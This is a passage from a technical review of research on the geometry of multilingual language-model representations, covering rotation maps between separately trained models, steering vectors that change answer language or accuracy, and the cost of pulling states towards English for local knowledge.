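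### Is the shared space neutral or English?

Researchers describe the middle layers in at least three ways, which conflict less than they seem to: as a language-neutral space, a space centred on English, or a set of components that languages partly share.

Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. If we add a constant vector to every concept part and subtract it from every language part, the hidden states don't change. We could choose the constant so that the English part is zero and call the concept space English, or so that the language parts average to zero and call it neutral. We can't tell from the hidden states alone which description is right. But the differences between language parts are the same under both descriptions, and we need only those differences to build a steering vector.

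We need something besides the sum to give "English-centred" a definite meaning. The logit lens compares middle-layer states with the vectors for actual words, and in Llama 2 the states are closer to the English words. The states in Qian and Scherrer's models also shift towards English before the content of the sentence appears. Both results point to an English bias in models trained largely on English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) shows that sentences in five languages converge towards a shared region in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, but it assumes, based on earlier work, that this region is English, so it adds only limited support for the bias.

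The neutral reading is wrong if it means that the states contain no trace of language. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), linear probes identified which of five languages a text was in with 99.8% accuracy on average. This result is consistent with the sum, which includes a language part that the probes can detect. The averaging experiments support a weaker version of the neutral reading, in which the model can use a concept without information about which language it came from. They are equally compatible with an English bias, because a shared concept part could lie close to English words.

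The third reading concerns which parts of the network process language. According to *Beyond Language* (2026), earlier research found that neurons specific to one language sit mostly in the first and last layers, while the middle layers are more general. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) patched individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In models with 8 and 24 billion parameters, the same heads carried the identity of the output language for French, German, Italian and Spanish. The pattern was more diffuse in a model with 1 billion parameters. Shared heads make a common geometry more plausible, since the same weights have to process the states of all four languages. However, the four languages are closely related, and the experiment does not directly support any of the three claims because it did not compare maps between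 languages.

How much structure languages share depends on the training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how often the same learned concepts were active for English sentences and their Mandarin translations. The overlap above chance was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, and higher in Llama and Qwen models. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found that Japanese and Korean did not fully join the shared region even in Llama 3 8B. A shift that works between English and French may therefore be a poor approximation for a more distant language in the same model.

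## Do separately trained models in different languages have matching geometry?

A multilingual model processes all its languages with the same weights, so the structure they share may come from the weights rather than the languages. Training a separate model on each language removes this explanation, and these models still have similar geometry. A rotation is enough to match most sentences with their translations, although the match is close only along the main directions.

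A shift alone cannot align separately trained models, because their coordinates are unrelated. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) compares the situation to two cartographers who each map England without a compass. Both maps may be correct, but they differ by an unknown angle. Even two English models need a rotation before their hidden states can be compared. The question is whether a rotation is enough, because that would mean the distances and angles in the two models agree.

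### Mapping word vectors

Researchers first asked this question about word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. A small network learns them by predicting which words occur near each other. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and fitted a matrix to map each word's vector to the vector of its translation. They tested the matrix on the next 1,000 words.

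The nearest vector belonged to the correct translation 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was correct 13% and 5% of the time. Vectors trained on billions of words raised the Spanish figure to 53%. These scores are somewhat too low because a synonym of the listed translation counted as a mistake. The matrix's flexibility can't explain the scores, since the test words weren't in the training pairs and there were several times more training pairs than coordinates.

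Later work restricted the matrix to a rotation or reflection, which Smith and colleagues say Xing and colleagues first proposed in 2015. Smith and colleagues argue that the similarity between an English word and an Italian word should not depend on which of the two we map. This requires that if W maps English to Italian, its transpose W' maps Italian to English. Mapping a word there and back should return the original vector, so WW' = I, which makes W a rotation or reflection. The argument gives the form a consistent map must take, but does not establish that such a map exists between two languages.

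With a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs, the rotation found 37% of Italian translations and least squares found 34%. Smith and colleagues then replaced the dictionary with words spelled the same in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA". Least squares fell to 1%, while their full method, which combines the rotation with a correction for words that are close to many others, reached 40%. A rotation is evidently much less sensitive to bad pairs than least squares.

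In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) aligned English and Italian word vectors without any translation pairs. They trained a classifier to distinguish mapped English vectors from Italian ones, while adjusting the mapping matrix to make the classifier fail. This roughly aligned the two sets of vectors. They then collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated them as a dictionary, and computed a Procrustes rotation from it. The method found 66.2% of translations from English to Italian, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

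This result is better evidence of matching shapes than a good fit to known pairs. In the earlier four-point example, matching only the covariances produced the right cloud but paired the points incorrectly. For English and Italian, the finer shape of the clouds was enough to match corresponding words.

### Where the shapes differ

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They linked each of the ten most frequent English words to its nearest neighbour, did the same for the German translations, and found that the two networks of links had different structures. The structures still differed when they compared only nouns. With Spanish, only one of ten random samples of nouns matched. The test is very strict, however, because moving one word slightly can change its nearest neighbour.

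They therefore also measured how much two networks differ. They computed the eigenvalues of a matrix built from each network's links, which are the same for two networks with the same structure. The measure is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' largest eigenvalues. The table shows it alongside retrieval accuracy for maps from English.

| Target language | No pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs | Difference between networks |
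|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% | 2.07 |
| Polish | 47% | 53% | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 33% | 39% | 3.14 |
| Greek | Under 0.1% | 43% | 5.01 |
| Estonian | Under 0.1% | 31% | 6.61 |
| Finnish | Under 0.1% | 28% | 7.33 |

The scores were near zero mostly because the search failed to find a map, not because no map exists. Pairing identically spelled words was enough to find a usable rotation for all three languages, and even without pairs, about one run in ten scored as high as Turkish. But Finnish still scored far below Spanish when both had pairs, so its geometry probably matches that of English less closely than Spanish's does.

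One explanation is that Finnish and Estonian express much of their grammar through word endings, so one English word corresponds to many forms. Søgaard and colleagues found that the method without pairs worked reasonably well between Estonian and Finnish (30%). Using a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not make the map from English work.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, proposed instead that much of the mismatch comes from too little training. Their best evidence comes from mapping English vectors trained on small samples of text onto English vectors trained on all of Wikipedia. The mapping matched every word to itself only when the sample contained at least a million sentences for frequent words, or five million for rare ones. Most languages with small Wikipedias have less text than that.

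They also compared Spanish with Basque. Each word scores 1 if its correct translation is the nearest vector, ½ if it is the second nearest, and so on, and their score is the average over words. Translation from English scored 0.291 higher into Spanish than into Basque. Giving both languages equal amounts of text reduced the gap to 0.251, and matching the topics reduced it to 0.243. Stripping the grammatical endings from words reduced it to 0.129.

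Vulić and colleagues conclude that differences between languages are not the main reason shapes fail to match. Their Basque figures don't support this very well, because most of the narrowing came from removing a grammatical difference, and that step worked largely by lowering the Spanish score from 0.663 to 0.533. For Quechua, equal amounts of text closed the gap, but both languages then scored below 0.1, which leaves little to compare. The English experiment shows that a lack of text can destroy the match on its own, but not that more text would always restore it.

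Languages may also match only in their broad structure, which would explain two findings. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate matrices to groups of similar words and found that the best matrix varied between groups, so no single linear map was right for all of them. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that the neighbour networks of two languages became more alike when the vectors had fewer dimensions.

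### From word vectors to hidden states

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, moved from word vectors to BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the context on both sides. They trained separate eight-layer models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese and fitted Procrustes rotations between them at each layer.

The rotations worked for single words, words in context and whole sentences, and they worked better for more closely related languages. Averaged word representations matched best in the higher layers, and sentences in the lower ones. CKA between two models predicted sentence retrieval well, with correlations above 0.9 for all four language pairs.

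They also checked whether a model could use the rotated states. They froze the lower layers of the English model and trained new layers on top to recognise names or parse grammar. They then fed these layers rotated states from other models, such as the Chinese one. This worked fairly well, though usually less well than training one model on both languages. Performance dropped less on parsing than on recognising names, which suggests that grammatical information is easier to align than information about particular people and places.

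The same study helps explain why one multilingual model aligns its languages without any translations. Removing all the vocabulary two languages shared lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by only about one point on average, while giving each language its own first six layers lowered it by about 23 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the languages' representations have similar shapes to begin with, and that shared weights make the model more likely to align them. This would also explain why a shift works so well within one model, while separate models need a rotation.

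### Nine models that never saw each other's languages

Zhou and colleagues give the strongest evidence so far on this question for models that generate text. They used the Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language, and mainly compared those for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. These nine models have the same design, with 12 layers, 768-dimensional hidden states and 125 million parameters, but different vocabularies and training texts. A language-identification tool classified at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English training sets as English, so accidental exposure to English is unlikely to explain much.

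For each of the 36 language pairs, the researchers ran translated sentences through both models and computed one weighted average state per sentence. On professionally translated sentences, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for true pairs and 0.17 after shuffling. When they compared individual words, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. True pairs were far above chance in both cases, but the score depends heavily on whether sentences or words are compared.

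Languages with similar grammar matched better. Across the 36 pairs, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with a measure of grammatical distance. The main text gives a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, though an appendix gives 0.85 and 0.77, a narrower gap. English also matched Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic well above chance.

CKA rose at every step as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes were also smaller, with 39 million parameters, so model size may account for part of the increase.

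A common design could give models similar geometry, so Zhou and colleagues also compared five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, built by different groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71 for true pairs and 0.18 for shuffled ones. In a comparison of two small English models from different families, CKA was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. This could make steering harder to transfer between models, because steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

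### Why does the map with the larger error find more translations?

The next experiment fitted maps between the Goldfish models. Each language pair had about 5,000 translated sentences, with 80% used for fitting and the rest for testing. There were many more sentence pairs than the 768 coordinates, which avoided the problem of undetermined directions that Peng and Søgaard had in Llama 2. The table gives averages for the last layer on held-out sentences.

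| Map | Retrieval accuracy (P@1) | Squared error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |

The rankings differ because squared error depends on the distance to the correct partner, whereas retrieval here used cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions.

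Suppose the correct French state is (4, 3) and another sentence has the state (5, 1). A rotation that gives the right direction but twice the correct length produces (8, 6). Its squared error is 25, but retrieval by direction still returns the correct sentence. An affine map might instead produce (4, 1), which has a squared error of 4 but is closer in direction to (5, 1), so retrieval returns the wrong sentence.

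The uneven shrinking described earlier for ridge regression probably causes mistakes of this kind. Some of the affine map's advantage in squared error may also come from its constant term, which the paper's rotation formula lacks and which lets the affine map match the means.

Rotations worked better in layers six to eight than in the last layer, finding 98% of partners for English and French and 92% for English and Arabic among about 5,000 candidates.

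Even when retrieval is high, the rotated states can be far from their partners. At layer eight, the error left after rotation was 79 to 93% as large as the target states. Retrieval can still succeed because the correct partner only has to be closer than the other candidates. About 90% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions in which the target states vary most, and about 70% lay outside the top fifty. The two models therefore match fairly well along the main directions and poorly along the rest, much as the word vectors did.

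Zhou and colleagues suggest that this leftover error may not matter if the model doesn't use those directions. Their retrieval test can't settle this, since a direction with little variation may still affect the output.

### Moving a country from one model to another

The patching test with capital cities, mentioned earlier as an example, shows more directly whether a model can use the rotated states. The researchers wrote prompts about the capitals of 30 countries in six languages. Suppose the English prompt is about Japan and the German prompt is about France. The test then runs as follows:

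1. The English model reads "The capital of Japan is", and the researchers save its hidden state for the last token of "Japan" at every layer.
2. They rotate each saved state with the rotation for that layer. They fitted these rotations on whole sentences and do not adjust them for the new task.
3. The German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". From a chosen layer to the last one, they replace its state for the last token of "Frankreich" with the rotated English state.
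4. They compare the probability of the first token of "Tokio" with its probability in the German model without the replacement.

The patch counts as a success if that probability rises by any amount, even if "Tokio" remains less likely than "Paris". The abstract says that patching "flips the prediction to the English model's answer in most cases", but this measure cannot establish that.

Rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85% of the 870 country combinations for each target language (French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese). When the target model received its own state for the other country, the rate was 76 to 98%. Random states succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states succeeded less often.

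These figures use the starting layer that gave the best results for each language, which could inflate them. The inflation seems modest, because the rate for German only fell from 85% to 80% with a fixed starting layer. The researchers also used that fixed layer to test other kinds of fact in German, without refitting the rotations. The table shows the four kinds with the most examples.

| Fact | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
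|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |

The last row shows why chance is not always 50%. A random state nearly always made the correct continent less likely, perhaps because it made the model less likely to name any continent. In the three smaller sets of facts, about authors, composers and inventors, the rotated state also did better than the random one.

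A more serious concern is that a patch could raise the probability of capitals in general. The affine map did this, making both the original and new capitals more likely and often favouring the original, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main results. A stricter comparison is whether the new capital gains more than the original, but they report this only for the affine map, not for the rotation.

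The controls do not fully rule out the same problem for the rotation. The random states statistically resemble the English model's states in that model's own coordinates, so they don't resemble the German model's normal states. A better control would be to insert the rotated state for a third country, such as Brazil, and check whether "Tokio" still becomes more likely. If it does, the rotation may be transferring only the general idea of a country.

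The results are still promising because a rotation fitted on sentences had a clear effect on a different task at a different token. But the retrieval and patching tests covered only the small Goldfish models, and the patching test scored only the first token of each answer. It didn't test whether a model could keep writing normally after such a replacement.

### Do models converge on one representation of the world?

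The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If so, models trained in different languages should have matching geometry, and better models should match more closely. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns. Alignment rose with training data, and pairs of models that predicted text better had more similar representations.

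The criticisms of earlier evidence for the hypothesis apply only partly here. A rough version of Gröger and colleagues' chance correction, with the average shuffled score as the threshold, lowers the CKA only from 0.78 to about 0.73. The comparison also used the last layer throughout, so picking the best of many layers did not inflate the score. Koepke and colleagues' objection that agreement fades in large pools is harder to dismiss. Retrieval already fell when the training sentences were added to the candidates, and nobody knows what would happen with millions of candidates.

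Grammatical distance predicted alignment better than the models' skill at predicting text did. If representations reflected only the world, grammar should not matter much. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that these models are small and that grammar may matter less as models improve, but this experiment can't test that.

A more modest explanation is that models become similar when they learn similar tasks from similar data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) argues for a view of this kind, in which the data and the task shape the geometry, while the network's design and random starting point mainly affect the coordinates. Every model here learned by predicting text, and texts in different languages cover many of the same subjects.

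The word-vector results favour this explanation. Søgaard and colleagues found that mapping without translated word pairs worked much worse when the two languages' texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when the vectors came from different algorithms. The five independently built models show that a common design is not necessary. Separating the two explanations would require training capable models on text about different subjects and checking whether their geometry still matches.

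## Does mapping one language onto another change what a model does?

Mapping the hidden states of a language the model handles less well towards those of English raises the model's test scores, usually by a few points. In the main test, a fitted matrix beat a steering vector on all nine benchmarks, though by less than two points on eight of them. Changing the language a model writes in is easier, and often requires only one constant vector.

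### Adding an English version of the state

Wang and colleagues call their method INCLINE. As a reminder, they fit one matrix per layer to 500 translated sentence pairs and use it to change the last token's state in a test question:

h' = h + αhW.

The method adds α times the mapped state to the original, so its effect depends on the sign of α. Suppose a question has the state (3, 1) and the map turns it into (1, 3). With α = 0.5 the result is (3.5, 2.5), which points between the two. With α = −0.5 it is (2.5, −0.5), which points further from the mapped state than the original did.

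Wang and colleagues choose α between −1 and 1 for each language and task, using validation questions. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the best value was positive for Spanish and negative for Chinese. They suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English. With the negative value, which pushes states away from the mapped state, Chinese accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that INCLINE works by bringing states closer to English. The map may be inaccurate here, because they fitted it to the ends of ordinary sentences and applied it to the ends of test questions.

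Wang and colleagues do not explain how they fitted a full matrix to only 500 pairs, for which their published formula fails. They may have used the minimum-norm solution, which is the smallest matrix that fits every pair exactly. Each new pair adds equations that the matrix must satisfy, so its norm can only grow or stay the same. This is consistent with their results, in which the typical size of the entries in the last layer's matrix rose from 0.005 to 0.019 as the number of pairs rose from 200 to 1,400. Accuracy on Swahili stories did not keep improving with more pairs, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger matrices fit the training sentences too closely to work well on test questions.

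### How much does the matrix add?

The steering-vector method in the comparison is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference in means between English and non-English states. The table shows average accuracy over the non-English languages. In the translation column, Google Translate turns each question into English before the model reads it, and the last column is the model's score on the English questions. All rows use BLOOMZ-7B1-MT except MGSM, a set of school maths problems, which uses a version of Llama 2 7B trained for maths.

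| Benchmark | No steering | Vector | Matrix | Translation | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 61.62 | 63.96 | 65.22 | 73.31 | 76.40 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.96 | 78.16 | 79.92 | 76.63 | 91.46 |
| XCSQA (common sense) | 47.35 | 47.97 | 48.45 | 58.52 | 76.50 |
| MGSM (maths) | 39.35 | 39.43 | 42.85 | 46.70 | 51.20 |

The vector alone achieved about two thirds of the matrix's gain on XCOPA and XStoryCloze, but almost none of it on MGSM. The maths results are therefore the strongest evidence for using the matrix.

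However, the two methods differ in more than the matrix. CAA intervenes on a few layers at every token after the instruction, while INCLINE intervenes on all layers at only one token. These choices can matter a great deal. Another constant-vector method in the same study, which acts on selected attention heads, gained about one point on MGSM but cut translation quality from 46.1 BLEU to 2.9. Isolating the matrix's effect would require adding the difference in means at the same token and layers as INCLINE, a test that Wang and colleagues do not report.

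The results also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. On XStoryCloze, the matrix raised accuracy from 50.5% to 59.7% in Swahili and from 57.8% to 67.2% in Russian, while the vector reached only 52.6% and 61.6%. In Arabic and Indonesian, the vector beat the matrix by two to three points. The matrix evidently helped most in the languages where the model was weakest.

Some of the improvement on other models may not reflect better understanding. XStoryCloze offers two endings, so guessing should score 50%, but Mistral 7B scored 2.6% in Swahili without steering and 25.7% with it. A score that far below chance suggests the model mostly failed to give a usable answer, and that steering partly fixed this. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.4 points on average, but most of that came from Indonesian, which rose from 37.5% to 64.5%. The other six languages gained 1.8 points on average.

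INCLINE closes about 30% of the gap between a model's scores in other languages and its English scores on XStoryCloze and MGSM, 24% on XCOPA and only 4% on XCSQA. The English scores are a natural target because if a map replaced the last token's final state with exactly the one for the English question, the model would give the answer it gives in English.

Translating the question worked better than the matrix on five of the seven benchmarks Wang and colleagues tried. XStoryCloze is one of the exceptions, but only because of Hindi, where the model scored 50.7% with Google Translate's translations and 82.6% with its own, so something probably went wrong in the Google Translate run. Without Hindi, Google Translate would lead the matrix by 81.0% to 79.7%.

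INCLINE needs no outside translation system and adds little time. Fitting the matrices takes 172 seconds, and answering a question takes 0.80 seconds instead of 0.71. Asking the model to translate for itself is less reliable. Self-translation raised accuracy on Swahili XStoryCloze to 73.7%, far above INCLINE's result, but lowered average accuracy on MGSM to 21.4%.

### What can a tuned vector do?

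Results from *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) suggest that CAA's failure on MGSM does not extend to vectors in general. Kirtane and Huang gave models six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. To build a steering vector, they ran sets of solved problems through the model in both languages and took the average difference between the hidden states. They added this vector to push the model away from English and towards the language of the question, the opposite direction from INCLINE.

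The vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MGSM from 61.01% to 65.87%. When the questions in the worked examples were instead in the same language as the test question, the model reached 68.16%, so the vector achieved about two thirds of the gain from translated examples. With the vector, two Qwen models each gained just under three percentage points.

If steering towards English and steering away from it can both help, English states are probably not simply better. The model may instead benefit when its examples and its question look alike. Steering only the tokens of the English examples worked better on average than steering only the question, which fits this explanation, but the differences between positions were small.

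The gain also depends on tuning. For each language, Kirtane and Huang tried 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four choices of which tokens to steer. They picked the best combination on validation questions and tested it on 84 others, so each question is worth 1.2 percentage points. The chosen layer was 5 for French and 30 for Spanish. If the vector acted on one general mechanism for language, two languages this similar would probably not need such different layers.

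A control with random vectors raises a further doubt. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Llama scored 61.4% without steering, 64.3% with the language vectors and 63.4% with random vectors tuned the same way. The gain from random vectors was about two thirds as large as the gain from language vectors, perhaps because the random vectors disrupted a bias such as overusing one answer. Kirtane and Huang report this control only for XNLI, so it is unknown how much of the MGSM gain random vectors would have produced.

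They also built vectors from ordinary translated sentences, the kind of data Wang and colleagues used. These vectors raised the MGSM score by only one point and lowered the XNLI score by 2.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to require examples from the task itself, which suggests that the vectors contain more than the difference between two languages.

Results from moving vectors between tasks support this. On Qwen2.5 7B, vectors built from MSVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, lowered accuracy on XNLI from 75.19% to 47.98%. Accuracy on Thai fell to 29%, which is worse than guessing among three options. Kirtane and Huang attribute the drop to mathematical patterns in the vectors. But vectors from MGSM, which also consists of maths problems, did no harm on XNLI, so mathematics alone can't explain the drop. The vectors may also have been applied at the wrong strength, since Kirtane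 and Huang reused settings from earlier experiments and did not scale the vectors to a common length. The five other transfers between tasks did no harm, but only one raised accuracy by more than a point.

### Changing the language of the answer

Improving a model's answers and changing the language of its answers are different goals, and a method can achieve either without the other. On XStoryCloze the answer is a letter, so a method can raise the score without changing the language the model writes in. A model can also switch completely from German to Italian and still get the facts wrong. Someone who asks a question in Swahili may not be able to use a correct answer in English.

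Switching the output language and improving answers may also require different interventions. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, one constant vector switched a translation to English at a layer where the content of the inserted state made no difference. Answering correctly depends on that content, so a map meant to improve answers has to send each question to the right English state, not just to an average one.

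*CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures control over the output language using 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. A language identifier checks whether each answer is in the target language, and another model, Qwen3 8B, rates whether the answer is coherent and relevant to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

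| Method | In target language | Relevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| English instruction in the prompt | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

An unsteered model also gives relevant answers, but in the wrong language, so the weaker methods' high relevance does not show that they work.

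Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance within each group. The resulting direction works well for recognising a language but poorly for producing it, as in the earlier comparison of probes and steering vectors. The comparison between the two methods here is not quite even, because the difference in means used 10 million tokens per language and the discriminant analysis only 100,000.

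The method based on principal components comes closest to using a language's subspace. It finds the 20 directions along which the target language's hidden states vary most, projects the current hidden state onto them, rescales the projection to a fixed length, and adds it to the state. Unlike a steering vector, the added vector depends on the current hidden state. The method probably fails because these directions describe how texts differ within a language. Chang and colleagues found that languages vary along similar directions and that much of the difference between them lies in their means, which this method leaves out. The method also doesn't fit a map from one language to another, so its failure is not evidence against such maps.

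Even the best vector, the difference in means, worked badly for languages that the model probably knows less well. It scored 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian, and the instruction did better on all three. The instruction failed mainly when the target was English, where it scored 7.1, because Llama kept answering in the language of the question. The ranking also depends on the model. On Aya Expanse 8B, the English instruction scored 90.2 and the difference in means scored 83.1.

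Steering can also change how well a model's representations of different languages align. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (Sundar, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect for a method that manipulates selected neurons, as an alternative to fine-tuning, which requires more data and computing power.

### A vector against a learned map

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares a vector with a matrix more directly. Its aim is to stop models from answering in the wrong language. For each language, the method averages the hidden states over a set of translated sentences and subtracts the average over all languages, which leaves a vector r for that language. To move from a source language to a target language, it adds r_target − r_source, scaled to a chosen length, at every layer.

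Their second version adds a learned term to this vector:

h' = h + αv + [h, r_target, r_source]AB.

Here v is the scaled difference, the brackets join three vectors into one row, and A and B are narrow matrices whose product has low rank. For any fixed pair of languages, r_target and r_source are constants, so the formula reduces to an affine map hW + b in which W is the identity plus a low-rank matrix. Sterz and colleagues train A and B on 4,400 prompts and answers, which they had translated into 18 languages, rather than fitting the map by regression between paired states.

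They tested both versions on MultiQ, a set of simple questions, with an instruction to answer in a different language from the question. An answer counted as correct only if it was also in the requested language.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Vector | Vector and learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines in requested language | 33.1 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| | Correct answers | 16.6 | 25.4 | 40.6 |
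| Qwen2.5 7B | Lines in requested language | 58.0 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| | Correct answers | 27.8 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lines in requested language | 35.7 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| | Correct answers | 17.9 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

The learned map added little to the vector's control over the output language, except on Gemma. Sterz and colleagues conclude that steering with the difference between two language vectors already works very well. This further supports the shift claim for the output language.

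Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of lines in the requested language roughly estimates how often Llama was right when it used that language. The ratio is about 50% without steering, 27% with the vector and 44% with the learned map. Part of the drop may occur because steering also makes the model answer harder questions in the requested language. Still, the vector seems to have damaged some of Llama's answers, and the learned map avoided most of that damage. On Qwen and Gemma, the ratio fell from about 50% to about 36% with either method, so the learned map had a large advantage only on Llama.

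Even for Llama, the improvement may not come from using a matrix. The map was trained on good answers to instructions, so it could have learned to improve the model's answers in general. A constant vector trained on the same 4,400 examples would be the right control. There is also no test of whether a full matrix fitted by regression on paired states switches the output language, which is the experiment needed for Herasymenko's English-to-French map.

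### Using one language's vector in another

Under the shift claim, French states are English states plus a constant. That constant cancels when we subtract the average state for literal sentences from the average state for metaphors, so both languages should have the same "metaphor" steering vector. If French were a rotated copy of English, we would usually have to rotate the English vector before using it to steer in French.

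Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested such vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages and four models. Without any rotation, a vector from one language raised the share of figurative continuations in another from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 comparisons. The average of the other languages' vectors worked at least as well as a language's own vector, and removing that average from the language's own vector made it less effective. In single-language tests, random vectors had little effect, so arbitrary perturbation probably can't explain the result.

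On Qwen3 8B, Bengali vectors raised the figurative share in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but vectors from other languages had no effect on Bengali text. A direction shared across languages may therefore not steer a model equally well in all of them.

### What a pull towards English costs

Some questions should have different answers in different languages. A model asked in Greek for the emergency number should probably not reply "911", but it would if a map perfectly replaced its Greek state with the English counterpart. The model would then lose local knowledge because the map worked as intended.

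Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, call this loss "cultural erasure". They tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One set of questions covered academic subjects, where the answer should be the same everywhere. The other covered local customs and facts. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the local questions so that only the language indicated the culture.

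Three training methods and a steering vector that pushes states towards English each raised the average score on academic questions and lowered it on local ones. The steering vector raised the academic score by just 0.3 points. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised it by 1.9 points but lowered the local score by 3.4, the largest loss of the four methods.

Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of local knowledge, because benchmarks like XCOPA and MGSM consist of translated questions with the same right answer in every language. Han and colleagues did not test INCLINE, so we don't know how much local knowledge it erases.

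They found that steering works best in the middle layers for shared knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. Steering both sets of layers, each with its own target, improved the balance but didn't remove the trade-off. This is an argument against applying one English map at every layer, as INCLINE does.

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to steer in the other direction, making Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Some of the test facts had several valid answers, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships. Manev built steering vectors by contrasting the model's preferred answer in English with its preferred answer in the other language.

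On held-out facts of this kind, steering brought the English answers closer to the target language's answers in eight of nine comparisons. It also disturbed the model's answers on ordinary facts that needed no correction, more than any other method in the study did. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the model's score on 182 ordinary subjects and improved it on only 36.

The vectors did not generalize to broader cultural questions either. Given a choice between an option typical of the local culture and one typical of English-speaking cultures, the model chose the local option 32.7% of the time without steering and 33.3% with it. It did so 86.0% of the time when the prompt asked it to adopt the perspective of someone from the target culture. The model could evidently answer from the local perspective, but vectors built from a few contrasting facts did not make it do so.

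## Do factual and counterfactual contexts have matching geometry?

From a model's middle layers onwards, its representations of true and false statements differ by roughly the same vector across many topics, which supports the shift claim. Contexts that contradict what the model learned in training are harder to describe with a single map, because a conversation can reverse how the model represents the topic under discussion while leaving its representations of general facts almost unchanged.

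### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

In Herasymenko's proposal to map factual geometry onto counterfactual geometry, the word "counterfactual" could refer to at least three kinds of pairs:

- A true statement and a false one, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada".
- The same statement with and without a context that denies it. The model reads "The capital of France is Paris" either alone or after a passage claiming that the capital is London.
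- The same text with one property changed. Two prompts might contain the same false passage and the same question, but one tells the model to use the passage and the other tells it to ignore the passage.

A map that works for one kind of pair may fail for another. Pairing true statements with false ones raises a further problem because a true statement has no unique false counterpart. A false statement could place Chicago in Canada, Poland or Japan, so a regression from true to false states depends on which falsehoods the researcher picks.

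### A direction that separates true from false

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied simple true and false statements without a contradicting context. The statements were about cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger, and the models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

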